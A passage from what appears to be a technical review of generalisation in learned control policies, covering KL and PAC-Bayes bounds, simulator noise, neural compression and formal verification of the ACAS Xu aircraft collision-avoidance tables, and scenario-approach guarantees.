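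They add a penalty, λ × KL(m‖γ), to the training cost. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far m departs from a distribution γ fixed in advance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is infinite if m puts all its weight on a few exact settings, so the penalty keeps the units spread out. Majumdar and colleagues' PAC-Bayes guarantees also include a penalty for moving away from a distribution chosen beforehand. In practice, one can approximate the penalised solution by adding random noise to every gradient step and pulling the weights towards zero.

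For a problem with T steps, Baros and colleagues prove that

average generalisation gap ≤ (c/(λn)) × E[(1 + ‖Z‖)ᴬ]

where c is a constant, Z stands for all the random events in a run and A is at most 4T + 14. The width of the network does not appear.

The proof starts from the fact that the generalisation gap equals the average difference between a run's cost under a policy trained with that run replaced by another and its cost under a policy trained on it. In the steering example, this difference is s(1 + 1/k) − s(1 − 1/k) = 2s/k. Each run makes up 1/n of the data, and the penalty limits how far m can move when one run is replaced, so the gap shrinks as 1/n. Fabiani's bound uses the same kind of sensitivity to one training example.

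A stronger penalty narrows the gap but raises the training cost. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the bounds on the gap and on the increase in training cost do too. Baros and colleagues measure this increase from the lowest possible training cost, which is a poor baseline when a policy reaches it by memorising. In the steering problem, the lowest possible training cost is 0, but every policy has an expected cost of at least s. The same argument works better with u = −x as the comparison. The penalised policy then costs at most s plus terms that shrink as 1/√n.

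The theorem assumes that the training runs are independent, that the policy does not influence the random events, and that the engineer knows how the system responds to the policy's actions. The future cost must also be convex in m, which Baros and colleagues call somewhat restrictive, although they expect mild violations to matter little in practice. The exponent A can reach 214 for a run of 50 steps, so the bound is useful for its dependence on n and λ, not as a numerical guarantee. The bound also covers only the gap, and a policy with a small gap can still be far from optimal. This can happen with their method because it trains a separate network for each step on states reached by a fixed reference policy, which may explore poorly.

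Their first experiment repeats the investment problem with 10 stocks. Without the penalty, the gaps were often enormous and still unacceptable with 1,000 training paths. With the penalty, the gap followed the 1/n line from as few as 8 paths, and networks with 10 hidden units did about as well as wider ones. A policy that invests nothing would also have a small gap, so these results do not show whether the penalised policies invested well.

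The second experiment does test performance, on a task where a boat or plane has 50 steps to reach a target on the far side of a round obstacle in a random crosswind. The penalised policy was trained on 100 simulated wind records and tested on 1,000 new ones. It steered round the obstacle by going with the wind, and also coped with areas near the obstacle that no training run had visited. An unpenalised policy hit the obstacle under at least one new wind record. The difference was smaller than in the investment problem. Baros and colleagues attribute this partly to early stopping, which limited how far the unpenalised network could overlearn.

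### Fresh noise from a simulator

If a simulator produces the gusts, a simpler remedy is to draw new ones for every training step. Memorising a gust then doesn't help the controller, because that gust never recurs. On average, each training step follows the gradient of the expected cost. Reppen, Soner and Tissot-Daguette (2022), in *Deep Stochastic Optimization in Finance*, argue that training with unlimited new data should therefore lead to the policy that is best on average. But a large enough network trained on a fixed data set eventually drifts towards memorising it.

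Redrawing the noise during training is now common. *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions* (2026) draws independent samples at every training iteration, and He et al. generate new paths at every update for the reference policies in some of their examples.

The older PEGASUS method (Ng and Jordan, 2000) instead deliberately draws the simulator's random numbers once and reuses them to evaluate every policy. A policy's estimated value is then no longer random, so any standard optimisation method can search for the best policy. For problems with two possible actions, Ng and Jordan prove that if the class of policies is simple enough, a moderate number of scenarios gives accurate estimates for all policies at once, however complicated the system is. A simple class of policies is no longer sufficient when there are infinitely many actions, such as steering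 angles. Reusing random numbers therefore suits small policies, but drawing new ones is safer for large networks.

Training on fresh noise requires a model of the random events, and often there isn't a good one. Baros and colleagues give the example of planning a flight, where they train directly on recorded winds because the weather is much harder to model than an aircraft's fuel consumption. More simulation can't remove the errors caused by a wrong model. If the simulated gusts average zero but the real ones push the car 5 cm to the left on average, the policy u = −x has a cost of s + 25, however long it is trained. Reppen and Soner therefore consider it crucial to fit the simulator to real data.

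Recorded gusts can sometimes provide the fresh noise. In the steering problem, an engineer could pair each start with a randomly chosen recorded gust every time that start comes up in training. The network can then no longer match gusts to starts, so it learns to cancel the average of all n gusts, and its expected cost is s(1 + 1/n). This works only because the gusts do not depend on the car's position. If the road crosses a bridge where the wind always comes from the left, shuffling spreads the bridge's gusts over the whole road and hides a real pattern the policy should learn.

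Changing the gusts in every run also leaves the rest of the scenario unchanged, so a policy that trains on the same ten roads can still overfit to them.

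## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks that copy a decision table

One remedy for overfitting to a few training scenarios is to train on a grid that covers every possible scenario. Unlike in road driving, this is feasible for an encounter between two aircraft, because seven numbers describe the encounter well enough to choose a manoeuvre.

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns.

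Engineers compute all the advice in advance. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward R for each action in each state, and the probability T of each possible next state. Collisions carry a large penalty and unnecessary alerts a small one. A method called dynamic programming then gives every advisory a in every state s a score Q(s, a). It starts with all scores at zero and repeats the update

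Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. The sum runs over the next states s′, the maximum is over the next advisories a′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

ACAS Xu looks up its turn advisories in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the table's seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The table stores a score for each advisory at 120 million grid points and takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers shrank it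 by a factor of 180. To run on older certified avionics, it would have to fit into about 120 MB.

### Training networks on the table

Julian and colleagues replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. It has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of the whole set as about 3 MB, roughly 700 times smaller than the table. Only one network runs at a time, so the set is slightly faster than the table, whereas a single large network had been 50 times slower.

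The networks train on the table's scores at every grid point. Ordinary squared error is a poor training loss because the advisory depends only on which score is highest. If the table scores strong left at 10.0 and clear of conflict at 9.8, a network that outputs 9.8 and 9.9 has made two tiny errors, but the advisory changes from a strong left turn to no turn. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. In an early test with one large network, this raised agreement with the table's turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

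The networks here are meant to fit the table closely, and doing so cannot cause harm in the way described for recorded gusts. Each score is already an average over the random movements of both aircraft, so it contains no single gust to memorise. The fully trained large network's advisory differed from the table's at only 2% of grid points. Decision trees, another way of compressing the table, differed at more than 6% even when they took up 100 MB.

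### What the grid leaves out

A real encounter seldom falls exactly on a grid point, so the policy must generalise to the states in between. The original table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, while a network's scores change smoothly between points. This smoothing can improve the policy. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the large network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.55. A near mid-air collision, called a "collision" in the rest of this section, is an approach to within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. In one encounter that Julian and colleagues show, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided a collision.

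The grid also contains no sequences of advisories. Because the system runs in closed loop, a policy can match the table well at single points and still do worse over a whole encounter. This happened to the first set of 45 networks when Julian and colleagues compared them with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Controller | Collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
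|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Trained without the abrupt penalty | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| Also trained with the in-flight adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The researchers traced the problem to two causes. First, the table abruptly lowered the score of "clear of conflict" wherever the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and a small continuous network represents such a jump badly. They removed this penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. Second, the system adjusts the scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The training loss had widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so these adjustments often failed to change the advisory. Training on the advisories the table gives after adjustment largely solved this.

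If every simulated encounter counts equally, the table had about 1,470 collisions, with a standard error of about 38. The final networks' slightly lower rate could therefore easily be due to chance, but the first networks were worse by more than chance would explain.

Even 10 million simulated encounters cannot rule out a dangerous advisory, because each run tests only the states it passes through and the network could give one in a small region that no run enters. Clavière and colleagues cite a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, in a simulator that produces each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in real airspace.

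### Bounding the output over a region

Formal verification replaces the testing of single points with a proof about all the points in a region. To see how this works, suppose an intruder is between 0 and 1 mile away, and a tiny network computes the margin m by which the score for turning exceeds the score for "clear of conflict":

m = 0.6 + relu(x) − relu(2x − 1)

Here x is the distance in miles, and relu, as before, sets negative inputs to 0. The aircraft turns if m is positive. At distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 mile, m is 0.6, 1.1 and 0.6, but these three tests don't prove that m is positive at the distances in between.

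A verification tool instead passes the whole interval through the network. For x between 0 and 1, each relu term lies between 0 and 1, so m lies between 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4 and 0.6 + 1 − 0 = 1.6. This range is correct but too wide to settle the question, because its lower end combines the first term's value at x = 0 with the second term's value at x = 1, and x cannot be both.

The tool can then split the interval in half. From 0 to 0.5 miles the second term is zero, so m lies between 0.6 and 1.1. From 0.5 to 1 mile the first term lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1, so m lies between 0.1 and 1.6. Both ranges are positive, which proves that the aircraft turns at every distance up to a mile. Some tools also keep track of the formulas for the terms, which can narrow the range. In the upper half both terms are positive, so m simplifies to 1.6 − x and the exact range is 0.6 to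 1.1.

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for such tools. An early solver, Reluplex, checked ten properties of 45 prototype networks. One property was that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Some checks took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties, as 186 separate checks with a limit of 116 seconds each.

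However, each of these properties concerns only a single decision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call them sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, because a network could satisfy them all and still steer an aircraft into a collision over several steps.

### Following every reachable encounter

To prove safety over time, Julian and Kochenderfer combined bounds on the network's output with limits on how the aircraft can move. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two similar open-source systems. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents and uses nine networks, while HorizontalCAS advises turns and uses 40. Their method has five steps:

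1. Divide the space of encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it.
3. Mark as reachable all the cells in which an encounter could begin.
4. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region. Also mark cells at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder could appear.
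5. Repeat the fourth step until a collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the aircraft remains safe at every later step, because another second of flight cannot take it outside the set.

In one example cell, the intruder is flying level 200 to 210 feet above the aircraft, which is descending at 4 to 6 feet per second. The advisory is to descend, and the aircraft accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. Over one second, it descends 4 to 6 feet from its initial speed and another 6.1 feet (half of 12.2) from the acceleration, so the intruder is then 210.1 to 222.1 feet above it. If the acceleration may differ from 12.2 by up to 5 in either direction, the range widens to 207.6 to 224.6 feet. The whole of every cell that overlaps this range counts as reachable, so some states marked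 as reachable could never occur.

This overestimate makes a proof of safety valid for the real system, as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits. It also means that reaching a collision cell does not prove a collision can happen.

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries to the verification tool. The intruder flew level throughout. The aircraft accelerated at 12.2 ± δ feet per second squared after an ordinary advisory and 13.4 ± δ after a strengthened one, where δ is a tolerance. With no alert, its acceleration stayed below 3 + δ feet per second squared in either direction. The table below shows how the result depended on δ. The separations are from when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

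| Tolerance δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation not ruled out | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

Some of these limits are narrower than those used to design the decision table, which allowed for an intruder that climbs or dives and for larger accelerations when there is no alert. The table was designed to balance the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of alerts, so it allows some very unlikely collisions. The proof has to rule out every collision, so even a perfect copy of the table might fail under the wider limits.

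When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to respond up to three seconds late, many collision cells became reachable even with δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, the network switches its advice to "climb", and the pilot's late response can again be wrong. They fixed this with a rule outside the network that stops it from reversing its advice a second time, and then used the method to prove the system safe despite the delay.

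HorizontalCAS tolerated less variation. With δ = 0, meaning exact turn rates and an intruder that flies perfectly straight, the proof took 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. Even a slight increase in δ made a collision cell reachable. The original networks had already copied their table well, so the researchers made the table itself more cautious by lowering the penalty for alerts and recomputing it. New networks trained on this table alerted more often but remained provably safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

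Safety remained unproved under two other relaxed assumptions. If the intruder is as fast as the aircraft, the analysis cannot rule out a chase that ends in a collision. If position measurements can be wrong by 5% of the distance, many cells permit both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the network might alternate between them until the two aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals here too, but they did not test this.

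Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks the aircraft's positions only once a second and could miss a collision between checks. The objection matters little for the HorizontalCAS result with δ = 0, because the two aircraft get less than 400 feet closer in a second and the proved separation exceeds the collision limit by more than 500 feet. It matters more for VerticalCAS with δ = 5, where the margin is one foot.

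Clavière and colleagues developed a method that covers every moment in continuous time. They applied it to ACAS Xu networks with both aircraft at the same altitude and an intruder that keeps its course and speed. After 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states. The other 9.7% are undecided because the method cannot show that a collision actually occurs. Encounters with intruders approaching from ahead and to one side were the hardest to prove safe, with about 75% of starting states proved. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could hand control to a more robust system whenever an encounter starts in an unproved state.

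### From a yes or no to a probability

A proof of this kind fails if any collision is reachable, even if the movements that lead to it are very unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision for networks based on VerticalCAS.

They assumed a rather unreliable pilot. The aircraft responds one second late, and at each step there is a 20% chance that it accelerates in the opposite direction to its advisory. The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or does neither, with equal probability. Every collision cell has a probability of 1, and the bound for any other cell c follows from the cells that the aircraft could reach next:

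P(c) = max over advisories a possible in c of Σ pᵢ × (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a normal response. Suppose a network could advise either a climb or a descent within a cell, and each advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells after a climb have bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.10 for those outcomes, the climb contributes 0.005 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.025. If the worst cells after a descent have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20, the descent contributes 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.04 = 0.053. The cell's bound is the larger of the two, 0.053, even if the network advises a descent in only a small corner of the cell.

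The method takes the worst case twice at every step, so the bound is useless unless certain cells are small. It therefore splits a cell when the cells that one outcome can reach have very different bounds. Katz and colleagues first tried this with an intruder descending at 90 feet per second.

| Difference that triggers a split | Cells | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| No such splitting | 0.34 million | 1.0 |
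| 0.5 | 0.69 million | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also splitting where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The network is the same in every row, so the fall from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from a more precise analysis.

The full calculation took about 10 days. For two aircraft in level flight, 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, the probability of a collision is at most 0.0473. The highest bound for any starting state at that time is 0.0605, which occurs when the intruder is about 660 feet below the aircraft and both are descending rapidly. These figures apply only to encounters in which the aircraft will come close horizontally and the pilot behaves as assumed, so they are not comparable with the 1.45 collisions per 10,000 in the earlier simulations or with a failure rate per flight hour.

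Katz and colleagues also estimated the risk by simulation and calculated it for the original table. Both results were only slightly below the bound, which suggests that most of the risk comes from the assumed behaviour of the two aircraft rather than from the network's copying errors. The method also exposed a mistake in how they had generated the network policy, which they say would have been easy to overlook.

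### Verification and certification in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools still mostly address single decisions rather than whole encounters. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" in a single decision when its inputs follow a given distribution. Its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, at a similar speed.

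Another approach is to correct every error in the copy. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compare a trained network with the table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In use, the system checks this list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the current state is not on it. The researchers train on the whole grid without a validation set and note that overfitting is "in fact encouraged", since the network only has to memorise a known function.

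Christensen and colleagues built such systems for the open-source HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% and 97.77% of grid points, and the complete systems took up 4.76 and 222.83 MiB. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. They report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the first system and slightly more than one for the second, but they compare both with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, and the tables they compressed are much smaller. Because their networks return only the best advisory and no scores, a plain list with one byte per grid point would store the same advisories in about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. The result therefore supports the method of correction better than the use of a network.

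The guarantee applies only to grid points. The system rounds every real state to the nearest one, so it loses the smooth interpolation that may have helped the earlier networks outperform their table. Christensen and colleagues say that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, which is true of agreement with the table on the grid. Closed-loop analysis is still needed to determine whether rounding is harmless and whether a sequence of correct advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

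The claim matters because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that requires a measurable bound on generalisation. Christensen and colleagues note that, according to the same guidance, statistical bounds, which infer performance from a sample of cases, are usually too loose for large networks. Checking every point on the grid avoids this problem, but only works for systems with few enough inputs to enumerate. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at a similar spacing, the full range of ACAS Xu encounters would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

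Rules for certifying such systems are still in preparation. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and proposed a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It extended the draft guidance to reinforcement learning and opened it to comment for ten weeks. A second rule proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

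The technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning, where there may be no table to check a policy against, is due in mid-2027.

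## Obstacle avoidance with a guarantee for new environments

Engineers could check the aircraft networks at every point of a grid because seven numbers describe an encounter. No such grid exists for a robot that drives between trees or boxes, because each obstacle adds its own position and width. Two bodies of theory, PAC-Bayes control and the scenario approach, instead treat the training environments as a random sample. Engineers can use either one to calculate an upper limit on how often the robot will fail in new environments, without a separate test set.

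### Fifty policies for one robot

Majumdar and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that drives at a constant 2.5 metres per second into a walled field of 20 to 40 upright cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 20 rays, up to 5 metres. Each run lasts five seconds and scores 1 if the robot hits anything and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability of a collision.

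The policy turns the robot by an amount that depends directly on the sensor readings:

turn = K₁/y₁ + K₂/y₂ + … + K₂₀/y₂₀

Here yᵢ is the distance along ray i and Kᵢ is a fixed weight. Close obstacles produce large terms, so the robot turns away from them. Two numbers determine all 20 weights. The researchers tried five values of one and ten of the other, which gave 50 candidate policies. None is a neural network. The list is short enough to simulate every candidate in every training environment. With 1,000 environments, that takes 50,000 simulations of about a hundredth of a second each.

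Suppose an engineer picks one of the 50 policies before running any of them, and it then collides in 80 of the 1,000 environments. Its collision rate of 8% is a fair estimate of how often it will collide in new environments. If the engineer instead runs all 50 and keeps the one with the fewest collisions, its low count may be partly due to luck, and the effect of luck can grow with the number of candidates. A valid guarantee has to account for this selection.

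### Prior, posterior and the bound

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measures this penalty with two probability distributions over policies. The engineer fixes the prior, P₀, before looking at the training environments. For the robot, the prior gives each of the 50 policies a probability of 1/50. Training then produces the posterior, P, which shifts probability towards policies that did well. In use, the robot draws its policy at random from P. The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but P does not have to be calculated with Bayes's rule. The guarantee holds for any prior, although a badly chosen one weakens it.

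The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π) × ln[P(π)/P₀(π)]

The sum runs over all policies π. If training leaves the 50 equal probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0. If training divides all the probability equally among five policies, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If training puts all the probability on one policy, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9.

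With N independent training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Both costs are averages over the policies in P, so a single policy drawn from P may do worse than the bound. The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training environments. If δ is 0.01 and a hundred engineers each collected their own environments, on average at most one of them would get a false guarantee.

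Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the right-hand side:

1. Fix the prior and δ.
2. Run every policy in every training environment and record the costs.
3. Find the probabilities P that make the sum of training cost and square root as small as possible. For a fixed size of the square root this is a convex problem, which a computer can solve exactly, so the program tries 100 sizes and keeps the best result.
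4. Calculate the final guarantee for the chosen P with a slightly tighter formula.

The square-root term penalises fitting the training environments closely, so it also limits the overlearning that Reppen and Soner describe.

### What the bound can and cannot rank

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(2√N/δ) is about 8.75. Suppose training a larger class of policies, such as neural networks, could produce either of two posteriors.

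| | Training cost | KL | Square root | Bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fit, close to the prior | 0.08 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Close fit, far from the prior | 0.02 | 80 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Training that minimises the bound chooses the loose fit, because the engineer can promise a collision rate of at most 18% for it, compared with 23% for the close fit. The close fit could still be the better posterior. Both bounds would be correct if the true collision rates were 10% for the loose fit and 3% for the close fit.

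The ranking can even change while the policies stay the same. With 10,000 environments and the same training costs and divergences, the bounds would be 0.11 for the loose fit and 0.09 for the close fit. The tighter formula in step 4 also reverses the order, without any extra data. It replaces the square root with the condition

kl(training cost‖expected cost) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The bound is the largest expected cost that satisfies the condition. For the 1,000 environments in the table, it is 0.143 for the loose fit and 0.140 for the close fit.

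### How tight the guarantees were

For the simulated robot, Majumdar and colleagues compared the guarantee with an estimate of the true rate from 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision-free rate | Estimated collision-free rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A hundred environments were enough to find good policies among the 50. The other 9,900 hardly improved the robot's performance and served almost entirely to strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee from 1,000 environments is close to the one a separate test would give. If an engineer ran the trained policies in another 1,000 environments and counted 88 collisions, standard statistics would support a collision-free rate of about 89% with the same confidence. The PAC-Bayes guarantee is within about a percentage point of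 that, and it allows all the environments to be used for training.

A second version of the experiment confirms that a robot with a weaker guarantee can perform better. Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten weights freely instead of choosing from a list. The posterior was then a bell curve over each weight, and training adjusted its centre and width. Because a cost of 0 or 1 gives no gradient, training used the smallest distance to an obstacle instead. With 100 environments, the guaranteed rate was 77.6%, lower than the 82.2% for the list of 50, but the estimated true rate was higher, at 92.5% compared with 91.3%.

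The researchers also flew the method on a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that combines a quadcopter with fixed wings. They trained 100 candidate policies of the same simple kind in 1,000 simulated environments, using a model of the drone's turning fitted to flight data. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 five-second trials at 2 metres per second, in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres with obstacle layouts not used in training. The Swing has no sensor for obstacles, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

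These flights are consistent with the guarantee but test it only weakly. A drone with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed in at least 18 of 20 flights about 9% of the time. The guarantee also covers only environments and dynamics like those in the simulator, so the trials mainly tested how well the simulator matched the real drone.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a neural network in a simulated grasping task. The network chose where and at what angle a robot hand should grip an object, and training adjusted a distribution over the weights of its last three layers. They derived a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% from 2,000 training objects. The policy succeeded with 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78.0% for a network of the same design that minimised training cost alone. They attribute the difference to more overfitting in the second network. The four-point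 gap is about twice the standard error for tests of that size, so the evidence for a benefit is moderate.

### Neural controllers for few runs and unknown dynamics

Engineers often have far fewer than 1,000 training runs. In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) trained controllers using 32 recorded random starts, keeping eight of them for validation. Two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting an obstacle or each other. Each controller had about 900 adjustable parameters. Its structure keeps the closed loop stable whatever their values, which means a limited disturbance can never make the robots' motion grow without limit, but stability alone does not prevent collisions.

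Their bound applies to a single controller drawn from the posterior, which suits engineers who want to install one controller and keep it. The best posterior for this bound has a simple form:

P(θ) is proportional to P₀(θ) × exp[−λ × training cost of θ]

where θ is a setting of the controller's numbers. For costs between 0 and 1 they set λ = √(8N ln(1/δ)). With 32 runs and δ = 0.1, λ is about 24, so a controller whose training cost is higher by 0.1 keeps only about 9% of the weight it would otherwise have. With more runs λ grows, and the posterior concentrates on the controllers that fit best.

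The penalty greatly reduced collisions on 500 unseen runs. With one of the two network designs, controllers trained on cost alone collided in 4.6% of runs, and PAC-Bayes controllers in 0.7% to 0.9%. The unpenalised controllers had a slightly lower training cost (0.086 against about 0.088), so they had overfitted. With the other design, the rates were 5.3% and 0.7% to 0.9%, but the 5.3% figure varied widely over five repetitions. The simplest variant, which tracks a single set of weights, achieved most of the benefit. It amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting.

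The guarantees were much weaker than the performance. When Boroujeni and colleagues applied their computable bound directly, it exceeded 1 for up to 128 training runs, which made it useless because the cost itself cannot exceed 1. They therefore used part of the data to train a better prior and calculated the bound from the rest. This kept the prior independent of the data in the bound, as the theorem requires, and brought the bound below 1 with as few as four runs. They also proved that, if λ is divided in proportion to the data, training in two stages produces the same posterior as training in one. Whether the bound for a given distribution over controllers is informative can therefore depend on how the engineer divides the data.

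They assume that the engineer knows the system's dynamics, and they squash large costs so that none exceeds 1. Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, remove both restrictions for a finite list of controllers. Their example is a product line in which mass and friction vary from one unit to the next. With n runs for each controller, their bound is

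expected cost ≤ training cost + λB/(2n) + (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(m/δ))/λ

where m is the number of values of λ that the engineer tries and B is an upper limit on the average squared cost. The engineer calculates B from limits on how fast the state can grow, without knowing the exact dynamics.

For a small wheeled robot with a fixed but unknown motor response, ten runs per controller were enough to come within 2% of the cost of the best controller that knows the response. In another test, Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks on separate data, froze them, and used the bound only to assign them probabilities. This worked better than choosing among the ten at random, but it gives no guarantee for a network whose weights are still changing.

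The bound for the robot was loose because B has to allow for the worst possible growth. Even a stable system with a single state variable needs a lot of data for a useful bound. For that system, B is about 92, and the two extra terms add roughly 4 to the training cost with 100 runs per controller and 0.4 with 10,000. The starting state alone contributes 1 to the cost, so the bound is informative only with thousands of runs.

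### Counting the scenarios that determine a design

The scenario approach penalises complexity differently. An engineer chooses the best design that meets a requirement in all N sampled scenarios, then counts how many of them determined that design.

Suppose an engineer chooses the smallest safety margin that would have covered all 1,000 recorded sideways gusts. The largest gust alone determines this margin. More than 1% of future gusts would exceed it only if all 1,000 recorded gusts were weaker than the strength that exactly 1% of gusts exceed. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

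The general result applies to convex problems, in which a blend of two acceptable designs is always acceptable and the objective has no separate valleys. Let d be the number of quantities that the engineer adjusts, and let V be the probability that the finished design violates the requirement in a new scenario. Then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The sum is the probability that fewer than d of N independent events happen when each has probability ε. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, as for the gusts. With 1,000 scenarios and five adjustable quantities, the probability that the design fails in more than 2% of new scenarios is at most 0.000015. The formula contains nothing about the distribution of scenarios, so the engineer does not have to know it.

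This works because at most d scenarios can determine the solution of a convex problem with d quantities. In a non-convex problem the number may be much larger, and often nobody can limit it usefully in advance. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, solve this by counting after the design is finished. Their program removes one scenario at a time and recalculates the design. If the design stays the same, the scenario is unnecessary and stays out. If k scenarios remain at the end, the engineer can state, with confidence 1 − β, that the probability of violation is at most

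ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N × C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k))

and ε(N) is 1. The proof treats the unnecessary scenarios as a hidden test set. A design calculated from k particular scenarios does not depend on the other N − k. If it fails with a probability above ε, its chance of passing all of those others is below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Since nobody knew beforehand which k scenarios would matter, the proof multiplies this chance by the number of possible selections and adds the results for all values of k.

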